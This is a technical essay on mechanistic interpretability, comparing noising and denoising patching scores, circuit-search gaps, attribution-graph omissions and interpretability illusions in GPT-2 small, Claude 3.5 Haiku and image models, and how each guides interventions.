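GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the published circuit for name completion contains 26 of them. Duplicate token, previous token and induction heads detect that John appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this to make the name movers attend less to John, and the name movers copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the heads by the change in the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, using 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the corrupted prompts had three different names.

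| Head | Role | Denoising score (rank) | Interaction | Noising score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

L9H9 has the largest effect when the rest of the network has no information about Mary and John. When the rest has that information, replacing the head's output lowers performance by only 0.294, because the interaction cancels almost all of the head's pure effect. L9H6 ranks second by denoising, yet noising it improves the model's performance.

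Ranking heads by denoising corrects the low scores of these name movers but misses other heads. L5H5 helps detect a repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has none. Inserting L5H5's clean output into the corrupted run has almost no effect, because the heads it works with still have their corrupted values. Noising ranks all nine of the circuit's duplicate token, previous token and induction heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only L5H5 that high.

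Both scores are valid measurements, but they guide different interventions. Suppose an engineer wants to weaken name completion by replacing one head's output with its value from a corrupted prompt. The noising score measures the effect of that change, so L8H6 is the best choice. If she chose L9H9 based on the denoising score, her regret would be 1.214 − 0.294, or 0.92. If she instead wanted to produce the clean answer on a corrupted prompt by inserting one head's output, L9H9 would be the right choice and L8H6 would be useless. Choosing by the noising score would then give a regret of almost 2.6. These figures are averages over prompts whose scores varied widely, so the best head for a particular prompt may differ.

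### Choosing more than one component

Even the right single-component score may not help when an engineer changes several components. For two components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the result as a sum:

effect of noising both = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction of A and B

In another GPT-2 small task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate drops (0.891), because their functions partly overlap and each matters more when the other is ablated.

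A circuit with more components also has a cross-interaction for every set of three, every set of four, and so on. A 26-head circuit has about 67 million of these terms, none of which appears in the heads' separate scores.

Backup heads are an example of how this affects a ranking. The published circuit includes eight. For each one, the table gives the effect of noising it alone and its effect when the three name movers are also noised. The second number is the first plus the measured cross-interaction.

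| Backup head | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers noised |
|---|---|---|
| L9H7 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| L10H6 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| L10H10 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| L10H1 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| L10H2 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| L11H9 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| L9H0 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| L11H2 | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Suppose the engineer is going to noise the name movers and can also noise three backups. Going by the separate scores, she would pick L9H7, L10H6 and L10H10. If the backups don't interact much with each other, L10H2 would be a better third choice than L10H10 by about 0.21. She would also avoid L11H2, because noising it in the intact network helps the model. But once the name movers are noised, noising L11H2 hurts the model more than noising L10H10 does.

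The label "backup" is also unreliable. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 behave much like name movers, but noising the name movers barely changed the effects of these three heads.

Noising more heads can also do less damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads in the circuit, the gap between the right and wrong names fell by 4.75. When they noised all 144 heads, it fell by 3.68. The drop was smaller with all the heads noised on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Noising the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the gap by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been noised, because those heads then pushed the model towards the wrong name. An engineer who noised them as well, to make sure the behaviour was gone, would partly restore it.

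### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use a simpler scheme to explain which parts of a circuit the standard methods miss. They sort the connections that lead into a component into the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda described, and ADDER gates, in which each connection makes its own contribution. They then apply this scheme to three types of search:

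- *Greedy search* removes one connection at a time and permanently discards it if the output hardly changes.
- *Gradient estimation* approximates the effect of removing each connection while all the others stay in place.
- *Mask learning* trains a switch for every connection, looking for a small circuit that matches the full model's output.

All three find every connection in an ADDER gate, whether they use noising or denoising. The table shows what they find in the other gates.

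| Search | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | All | One | One | All |
| Gradient estimation | All | None | None | All |
| Mask learning | All | One | One | All |

When a greedy search uses noising on an OR gate with two connections, removing the first connection changes nothing, so the search discards it. Removing the second then breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps it. Which connection survives depends only on the order of the search. Gradient estimation scores each connection with the other still in place, so both look useless. Mask learning keeps one because a second would make the circuit larger without improving its output.

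Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to leave out parts of OR gates. Like the earlier single-head circuit, the resulting circuit can be highly faithful and still be a poor guide to switching the behaviour off.

Chen and colleagues propose running each search with both noising and denoising and combining the results. This roughly doubles the work but avoids testing combinations. Connections that appear only under noising are probably parts of AND gates, those only under denoising parts of OR gates, and those under both parts of ADDER gates. The sorting is approximate, and if one search returns many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections will end up in the wrong group, so the researchers kept the two circuits about the same size.

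Chen and colleagues tested the method on three GPT-2 small tasks, including name completion. Removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for gradient estimation, which misses OR gates completely under noising. The combined searches also gave more consistent circuits across random seeds. Faithfulness was mostly about the same, which they call a limitation because it makes the benefit hard to demonstrate. For someone who wants to switch a behaviour off, the damage from removing the circuit is more relevant than faithfulness.

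In the name-completion circuit, AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, while OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, which is unsurprising, since the researchers had classified these connections as OR partly because noising had missed them. Removing two had a much larger effect, which is better evidence that GPT-2 small contains something close to the overdetermination that Mueller had not yet seen in a large model.

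Even three gates can't describe every relation that matters to a decision. Noising the negative name mover L10H7 alone improves the model's score by 1.25, but only by 0.62 if S-inhibition head L8H6 is already noised, so how much harm L10H7 does depends on L8H6. The interaction between the two heads is positive, as in an AND gate, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that their relation doesn't fit the AND and OR scheme.

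### Interactions as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting interactions rather than trying to remove them from the scores. A large interaction is a warning that a component's importance depends on the prompt and on the state of the rest of the network, and its sign hints at why. In GPT-2 small, most heads with strongly negative interactions were name movers or similar backups, while those with strongly positive interactions mainly helped to detect the repeated name or pass that information on.

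This check takes little compute. Each pair of prompts needs one clean run, one corrupted run, and two patched runs per head, for a total of 290 runs on GPT-2 small. A researcher who already has the noising scores has done about half of them.

However, a small interaction does not prove that a component is independent of the others. L11H2 has an interaction of 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, yet its effect changes from −0.359 to 0.237 when the name movers are noised. The interaction compares only two states of the rest of the network, one with all clean inputs and one with all corrupted inputs. An engineer who plans to remove three particular heads needs to know what happens when only those heads are missing, and the interaction does not cover that state.

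The only guaranteed way to find such cases is to test combinations. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 sets of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise: keep the most damaging ablation, then find the one that adds the most damage. This can reveal a backup once the main component is gone, but in a pure OR gate, ablating either component alone has no effect, so the search may never select either. "Interpretability in the Wild", which mapped the name-completion circuit, found its backup heads by ablating whole groups of heads with similar functions. That left far fewer combinations to test, but the researchers first had to work out what each group did.

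## What do feature-based explanations leave out, and when does it matter?

A feature-based explanation can take the form of an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their effects on each other and on the output. Building the graph takes five steps, and each leaves out something that could change which intervention looks best.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

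A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a fixed vector, and the rebuilt activation is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by how active its feature is. The features show what the model represents at one point in the network, but not how an MLP turns one feature into another. A *transcoder* learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP.

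Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the main account of the method from the AI company Anthropic, used a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) the feature activations and ŷ(ℓ) the estimated MLP output, then:

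a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

JumpReLU replaces every value below a threshold with zero. Training sets the matrices W by minimising the squared error of ŷ plus a sparsity penalty, which favours explanations with few active features. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to tanh(c × length of the feature's output vector × activation), where c is a constant. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

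### Replacing the MLPs

The first step is to swap every MLP's output for the transcoder's estimate of it, which gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

The list of possible intervention points omits anything the transcoder has not learned as a feature. Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. If an engineer saw a "say during" feature in the graph for one prompt and suppressed it, the model might therefore still produce "during" on other prompts. Features became narrower as the transcoder grew, so a more accurate replacement model can make this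 problem worse. Researchers work around it by grouping related features by hand into *supernodes*.

A replacement model can also reach the right output through different steps from the original model's. Suppose an MLP in layer 1 adds a signal P to the stream when a certain word appears. An MLP in layer 2 responds to P by adding a signal Q, which raises the output by 3. A faithful transcoder would have one feature for P and another for Q. But a cross-layer transcoder can use a single layer 1 feature that responds to the word and supplies both signals. Both versions reproduce every MLP output perfectly, but the single feature has a lower sparsity penalty. If P and Q each have length 1 and c is 1, the penalty is 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52, for two features and tanh(√2), or 0.89, for the combined feature. Training therefore favours the combined feature, which leaves out the step from P to Q.

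Suppose an engineer wants to lower the output and can remove either signal, but removing Q carries a penalty of 1 for side effects.

| Change | Predicted output | Actual output | Predicted net gain | Actual net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove P in layer 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Remove Q in layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the replacement model, Q doesn't depend on P, so removing P looks useless. She removes Q, and her regret is 1.

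Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible real case. They gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and built one graph with a separate transcoder for each layer and another with a cross-layer transcoder. In the first graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph had no such chain. If the original model has this chain, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism, but the separate transcoders are also approximations, so they can't show whether it does. Cross-layer graphs are still easier to follow, with an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, and one missing feature is less likely to break a path.

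### Adding error nodes

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP's output is 10 and the estimate is 8, an *error node* supplies the other 2. After this correction and the freezing described below, the *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

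The local replacement model holds the error constant when someone intervenes. Suppose the error is 2, and removing an earlier feature lowers the estimate from 8 to 4. The model then predicts an output of 6. But the error may also have depended on that feature, and if removing the feature eliminates the error too, the real output is 4.

Error nodes affect other nodes but have no causes of their own, so researchers also can't trace a behaviour back past them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refuses a garbled request for password-stealing malware. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had activated the refusal features. An engineer who wanted to make such refusals more reliable would see the last part of the mechanism but not where it starts.

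The share that error nodes account for varies a lot between graphs. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that generates images from text prompts and processes text and image in separate streams for its first 19 blocks. When the target was a feature in the text stream, other features accounted for 84% of the input-dependent part of its value and error nodes for about 4%. For targets in the image stream, features accounted for 46% and error nodes for 30%.

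### Freezing attention

An attention head determines how much each position attends to the others, then moves information between them. An attribution graph keeps the attention pattern from the original run fixed, so it shows what information moved from one position to another but not why.

Ameisen and colleagues' graphs don't explain how a model directs its attention, and they say they found many cases in which this made the graphs "essentially useless". In one, Haiku was asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, and it correctly answered "(B)". The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to text after "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers also found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial. The graph did not connect them to the answer because they apparently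 work by directing attention. An engineer who relied on the graph would intervene on the "(b)" feature instead of the three that seem to mark the correct option.

Attention patterns are harder to break down because each attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the attending position and one from the position it attends to. With about a hundred active features at each position, a single score involves roughly 10,000 pairs. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) published a follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added this information to the graphs. The expanded graphs can be used to find intervention points that the original ones could not show, such as the features that made one position attend to another.

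The researchers also freeze the number by which the model divides each vector to normalise it. In the real model, an ablation changes this number, which is one source of self-repair. Freezing it can therefore make the graph show the wrong size for an effect even when the direction is right.

### Computing linear effects

With attention and normalisation frozen, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

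effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The input to feature t is the sum of these effects, including those from error nodes and the prompt's tokens, plus a constant. Feature t is active if this input exceeds its threshold. Suppose t has a threshold of 4 and receives 3 from one feature and 2 from another. The graph attributes 2 of t's 5 units of activation to the second feature. But removing that feature leaves an input of 3, which is below the threshold, so t switches off and loses all 5 units. The effects add up exactly on the original run, but they may not predict what happens after a change, because of the kind of interaction described in the previous section.

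By default, the graph shows only active features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, describes a case where inactive features matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that lead it to decline a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 4 from general features of a question and −6 from features for a familiar name. Its total input is −2, so it is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. If the model then invents an answer, an engineer who wants it to decline instead may need to activate this feature, but it won't be among the candidates she gets from the graph.

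Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works if the researcher can think of a suitable second prompt. They also suggest ablating features and listing the inactive ones that become active as a result, which could reveal backups too.

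### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. They take the absolute value of each effect and rescale the values so that the effects on each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of effects, the total influence along paths of every length is:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Pruning keeps or removes each node in the graph based on its influence on the output. With the default settings, it removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

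Influence is calculated from absolute values, so it measures how strongly a node is connected to the output but not whether it raises or lowers a particular answer. A low-influence node can also be a good intervention point if someone can amplify it strongly without side effects. The graph covers only one prompt, so it can't show side effects on others. In the image model, Mazur and colleagues also add up each feature's effects over all positions. A feature that helps the target in one part of the image and hurts it in another can therefore appear to have little effect.

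### How well do graphs predict real interventions?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. In the graph for "36+59=", one set of paths computes the last digit of the sum and another computes its approximate size. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. As expected from the graph, the last digit changed but the approximate size hardly did. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 changed the answer to 91.

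The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. For the whole local replacement model, the predicted and actual effects of a change pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over subsequent layers. The predicted sizes of the effects became especially inaccurate, perhaps because of the frozen normalisation.

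Several choices in the case studies made it easier to confirm a graph. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once and checked only the direction of the effect. They often tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed during the interventions, so these tests could not reveal mistakes caused by freezing attention. When an engineer edits a model that people will use, attention will change in response.

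Mazur and colleagues tested 86 graphs by removing single features from the original image model. From each graph, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, removed each one in turn, and measured how the other 29 changed. This gave 870 predictions per graph.

| Target of the graph | Mean rank correlation | Range across graphs | Mean linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
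| Image-stream feature (51 graphs) | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Text-stream feature (35 graphs) | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.73 | 0.74 |

The ablations were run in the original model because the graph comes from the local replacement model, which freezes attention, holds the errors fixed and replaces the MLPs with transcoders. An ablation in the replacement model would therefore agree with the graph even if the original model worked differently. Only an ablation in the original can show whether its attention shifts, or whether the part of an MLP that the transcoder missed also responds.

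The linear correlations are higher because a few very strong effects dominate them, and the graphs predicted those well. Among weak and moderate effects, features with nearly the same predicted influence could differ by a factor of ten or more in actual effect. A graph is therefore better at separating strong influences from weak ones than at ranking similar candidates, and engineers often need that ranking. The correlations also compare only the sizes of effects, so a feature that raises another and one that lowers it by the same amount would count as equally well predicted. The graphs came from the researchers' own case studies, not a random sample.

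The median rank correlation for image-stream targets was 0.64 on FLUX.1 [dev] and 0.57 on SD3.5-medium, two other image models, compared with 0.69 on the first model.

### Features that detect and features that act

People usually name a feature after the text that activates it, but a feature that responds to a concept in the input may do little to produce that concept in the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) call features that respond to a concept *input features* and those that produce it *output features*, and find that few features are good examples of both. Their output score measures how strongly amplifying a feature promotes the tokens associated with it. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

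Features are easy to mislabel from a single prompt. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, studied a feature that looked like a detector for the word "is" because it was active on that word in the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". On five other prompts, it was active on various small words, usually just before "capital", so they concluded that its role was to make the model say "capital". An engineer who thought it detected "is" would have had no reason to consider it when trying to change whether the model says "capital".

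Birardi and Paulo automated this kind of check and used it to sort features into groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin". To test whether the groups were useful for changing an answer, they suppressed the features for one US state and amplified those for another in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, without freezing attention. The model named the second state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs when they used the labelled groups, compared with 4.2% for features chosen by their influence in the graph and 0.7% for random features.

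The 72.8% success rate is somewhat inflated because the researchers counted a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. An engineer who tried only one combination would probably do worse. The rate also fell to 42% for naming the founder of the company behind a product and 19% for naming the painter of a picture. But the difference between 72.8% and 4.2% is strong evidence that the most influential nodes can be poor places to intervene.

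For the Dallas prompt, a more complete graph was not much better for choosing an intervention. The automatic method put 458 features into eight groups, and 53% of the influence from input to output passed through them. A person had chosen 21 features in five groups, which carried 30%. When the researchers used each set to redirect answers from the other 49 states to Austin, the automatic set succeeded for 40 states and the human one for 38.

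Mazur and colleagues made a similar comparison with images. Their model often draws an object in its usual colour even when the prompt asks for another, such as a red stop sign instead of a white one. They suppressed a feature for red along with three other features, and compared methods for choosing the other three. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced each image judged the results for eight prompts, with 30 images per prompt.

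| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three that stand out against a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus three that are often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Choosing features from the graph gave the highest success rate, although its lead over choosing features that are often active with the red one was not statistically significant. The best method depends on how bad it is to destroy the object. If one ruined image cancels out *k* successful ones, choosing from the graph scores 82.1 − 13.8*k* and choosing the most active features scores 64.2 − 0.4*k*, so the graph is the better of the two only if *k* is below about 1.3.

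Results also varied widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. For "a blue strawberry on a white plate", the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object in all 30 images, and these made up about nine tenths of all the objects they destroyed. The researchers suggest that a strawberry is recognisable partly by its colour. An engineer who didn't need to recolour strawberries would therefore have much more reason to use the graph.

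### The graph as a source of hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses about specific mechanisms, such as "feature A activates feature B", which researchers must check with interventions. They don't claim that the graph is complete. Their companion paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method public, also says that the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps.

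This is a reasonable defence, because a graph with many omissions can still suggest an intervention that nobody would otherwise have tried. In the image model, Mazur and colleagues found a layer 12 feature that was active on reflections. The graph traced this feature mainly to a similar one in layer 11, which they guessed would be less entangled with the surface of the water or mirror. They suppressed each feature in turn on 17 prompts. Among the images in which the reflection disappeared or faded, the surface stayed intact in 38 of 44 when they suppressed the layer 11 feature and in 18 of 48 when they suppressed the layer 12 feature. An engineer who found the layer 12 feature first and looked no further would have damaged the surface more often.

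However, the defence applies only to users who treat the graph as a hypothesis. They have to test the proposed change in the original model, with attention patterns free to change. They also have to look for candidates outside the graph, because testing its suggestions can rule out bad ones without revealing a better one that it omits. A second prompt can help them find features that were inactive on the first, and a graph that includes attention can help them find features that direct it. If much of the path to the output runs through error nodes, these steps may not be enough, and users will need candidates from another method, such as patching whole layers or heads.

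## Does a successful intervention show that the explanation was right?

Researchers often treat a successful edit as confirmation of an explanation, but it is weak evidence unless someone has also tried the edit in other places. Suppose an explanation attributes a behaviour to a few attention heads, and editing those heads changes the behaviour as predicted. The same edit might have worked just as well elsewhere, or it might have worked through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

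How weak depends on how often edits succeed at the wrong places. By Bayes' rule:

odds after a success = odds before × (chance of success at the right place) / (chance of success at a wrong place)

Suppose an edit at the right place always works. If edits at wrong places work 5% of the time, a success raises the odds that the explanation is right by a factor of 20. If they work 90% of the time, it raises the odds by a factor of only 1.1. A researcher can estimate how often edits at wrong places work by repeating the edit at random locations.

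### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran this control on a well-known result about truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following the original method, they trained a probe on each head to tell truthful answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then steered each of these heads with the average difference between its activations on truthful and false answers. Their score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so a model could not do well just by avoiding the questions.

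At first the explanation looked right, because steering the 16 selected heads worked much better than steering 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Wang and Veitch repeated the random choice 16 times, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

However, the probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations. If a head's activations separated true from false answers poorly, its probe was inaccurate and its steering vector was probably noisy too. Steering the random heads might have failed because their vectors were noisy, rather than because those heads were the wrong place to intervene.

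To give every location a fair chance, the researchers trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The training objective raised the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones. In each layer, the edit took this form:

new stream = old stream + (a · o) × (sum of W_h b_h over the chosen heads)

Here o holds the outputs of all the layer's heads, and W_h is the matrix that converts head h's output into a change to the residual stream. The learned parameters are b_h, the vector added at each head, and a, which makes the strength of the edit depend on the current activations.

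These trained edits worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as the best edits the researchers had found without restricting the location. But they often worked just as well at the 16 random heads. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the unrestricted result, though none of the five had an accurate probe. If the same share held across the model, a trained edit would succeed at about 213 of the 1,024 heads, so success at one head would do little to distinguish it from the others.

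They call the unrestricted result fine-tuning the entire model, but they trained only a small (rank-one) correction to each layer's attention output matrix. Changing all the weights might have worked better. The single-head edits may also be less local than they seem. As the method is described, only b is restricted to the chosen heads, while a can draw on every head in the layer, so an edit that acts through one head could use information about truthfulness from the others.

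The experiment shows that being able to make the model truthful by editing these heads does not imply that truthfulness is located in them. It does not show that location is irrelevant, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short. It also doesn't show that the probes found nothing, since the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers and not on what it writes. An engineer limited to simple steering vectors would have been right to choose the selected heads, but the explanation gave her no reason to prefer them once she could train the edit.

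Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits alone cannot be evidence for localization, whatever the behaviour. One counterexample shows that success is not proof, but it doesn't show that success is always uninformative, because edits at random places may fail much more often for other behaviours.

### A three-unit network

An edit can also succeed by creating a signal where the model has none. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. If v is a direction of length 1, and p is how far an activation extends along it, then:

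patched activation = base activation + (p of the source − p of the base) × v

Their example is a network that takes a number x and outputs the same number. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The number reaches the output through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, so h₁ is *disconnected*. The unit h₂ is *dormant* because it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if something changed it.

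In this example, the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The mixed direction in the table points equally along h₁ and h₂, so v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0).

| What is copied from the source | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The mixed direction | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

Patching the mixed direction changes the output to 5, as patching h₃ does. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁, and the patch divides this difference equally between h₁ and h₂. The 2 added to h₁ has no effect on the output, but the 2 added to h₂ is doubled, which raises the output by 4.

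A researcher who had tried only the mixed direction could conclude that h₁ and h₂ carry the number. If an engineer relied on that conclusion and switched off both units, when she should have switched off h₃, the output would still be 1.

### The same illusion in language models

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small during name completion. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use the residual stream to signal to the name movers whether the repeated name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP lies between those heads and the name movers, but earlier work had found that it contributed almost nothing.

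The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired output. They patched between sentences that gave the two names in opposite orders and measured how much this reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. A 100% reduction would close the gap.

| What is patched | Fall in the gap | Answers switched to the wrong name |
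|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction in the MLP reduced the gap by 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP slightly widened it. Most of this reduction depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values, which its output weights compress into 768, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. With that part removed, the direction reduced the gap by only 13.5%. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test, in which the part removed was the one that does not affect where the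 name movers attend. Further checks also supported this direction.

Training a direction can produce this illusion even in an MLP that has learned nothing. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. They argue that a misleading direction probably exists in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

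Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL closely resemble an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. ROME can therefore succeed by using a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not found them.

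Researchers disagree about whether to call this an illusion. The MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, in which case patching one direction would separate them. The mathematics fits both interpretations. Even in the three-unit network, rotating the coordinates makes the mixed direction the one that carries the number. Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream that bypasses it. They also think strong signals are unlikely to cancel almost exactly in so many MLPs, and the result with random weights supports their view.

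Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, quote them as treating well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". This position is reasonable if "structure" includes everything the network could do after an intervention. It helps less in explaining how GPT-2 small completes names in ordinary text, where the pathway is not in use.

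The dispute doesn't change the measurements, so an engineer can act without settling it. She should expect the gap to fall by about 47% on similar prompts if she can patch the learned direction, but no benefit if she can only replace the whole MLP's activations.

### How training inflates an effect

Part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. In a made-up example, a state holds two numbers, and the output is three times the first plus four times the second. Switching from the base input to the source input raises the first number by 1 and doesn't change the second.

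| What is copied from the source | Change in the two numbers | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 1, 0 | 3 |
| The part along (2, 1) | 0.8, 0.4 | 4 |
| The rest | 0.2, −0.4 | −1 |

The patch along (2, 1) has a larger effect than patching the whole state because it raises the second number, which the input never changes. The patch leaves out the rest of the difference between the two states, which would lower that number again. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts like these add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

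DAS usually trains its direction with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer, so it favours directions like (2, 1). Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the input. DAS exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and for a typical task its effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained the same initial directions to match the effect of switching the input, the result was typically within 3% of that effect, so most of the excess came from the objective.

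Inside six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. This can be misleading. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers also patched a second place to help it. Most of these DAS effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of switching the input.

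In a test on one movie review, the patch with the larger effect could easily mislead an engineer. The model was given the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and had to complete "This movie is". The researchers replaced the model's layer 10 state at the word "cherished" with the state at the matching word in a negative review. Replacing the whole state produced 9% of the effect of switching the reviews, while replacing only the component along the direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) produced 86%. When they held later attention patterns fixed, the DAS effect fell to 9%, so nearly all the excess came from changes in what later heads attended to.

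An engineer who planned to use that exact direction on similar reviews could rely on the 86%. But if she took it as evidence that the model carries most of the sentiment through that word at layer 10, and replaced the whole state there, she would get only 9%.

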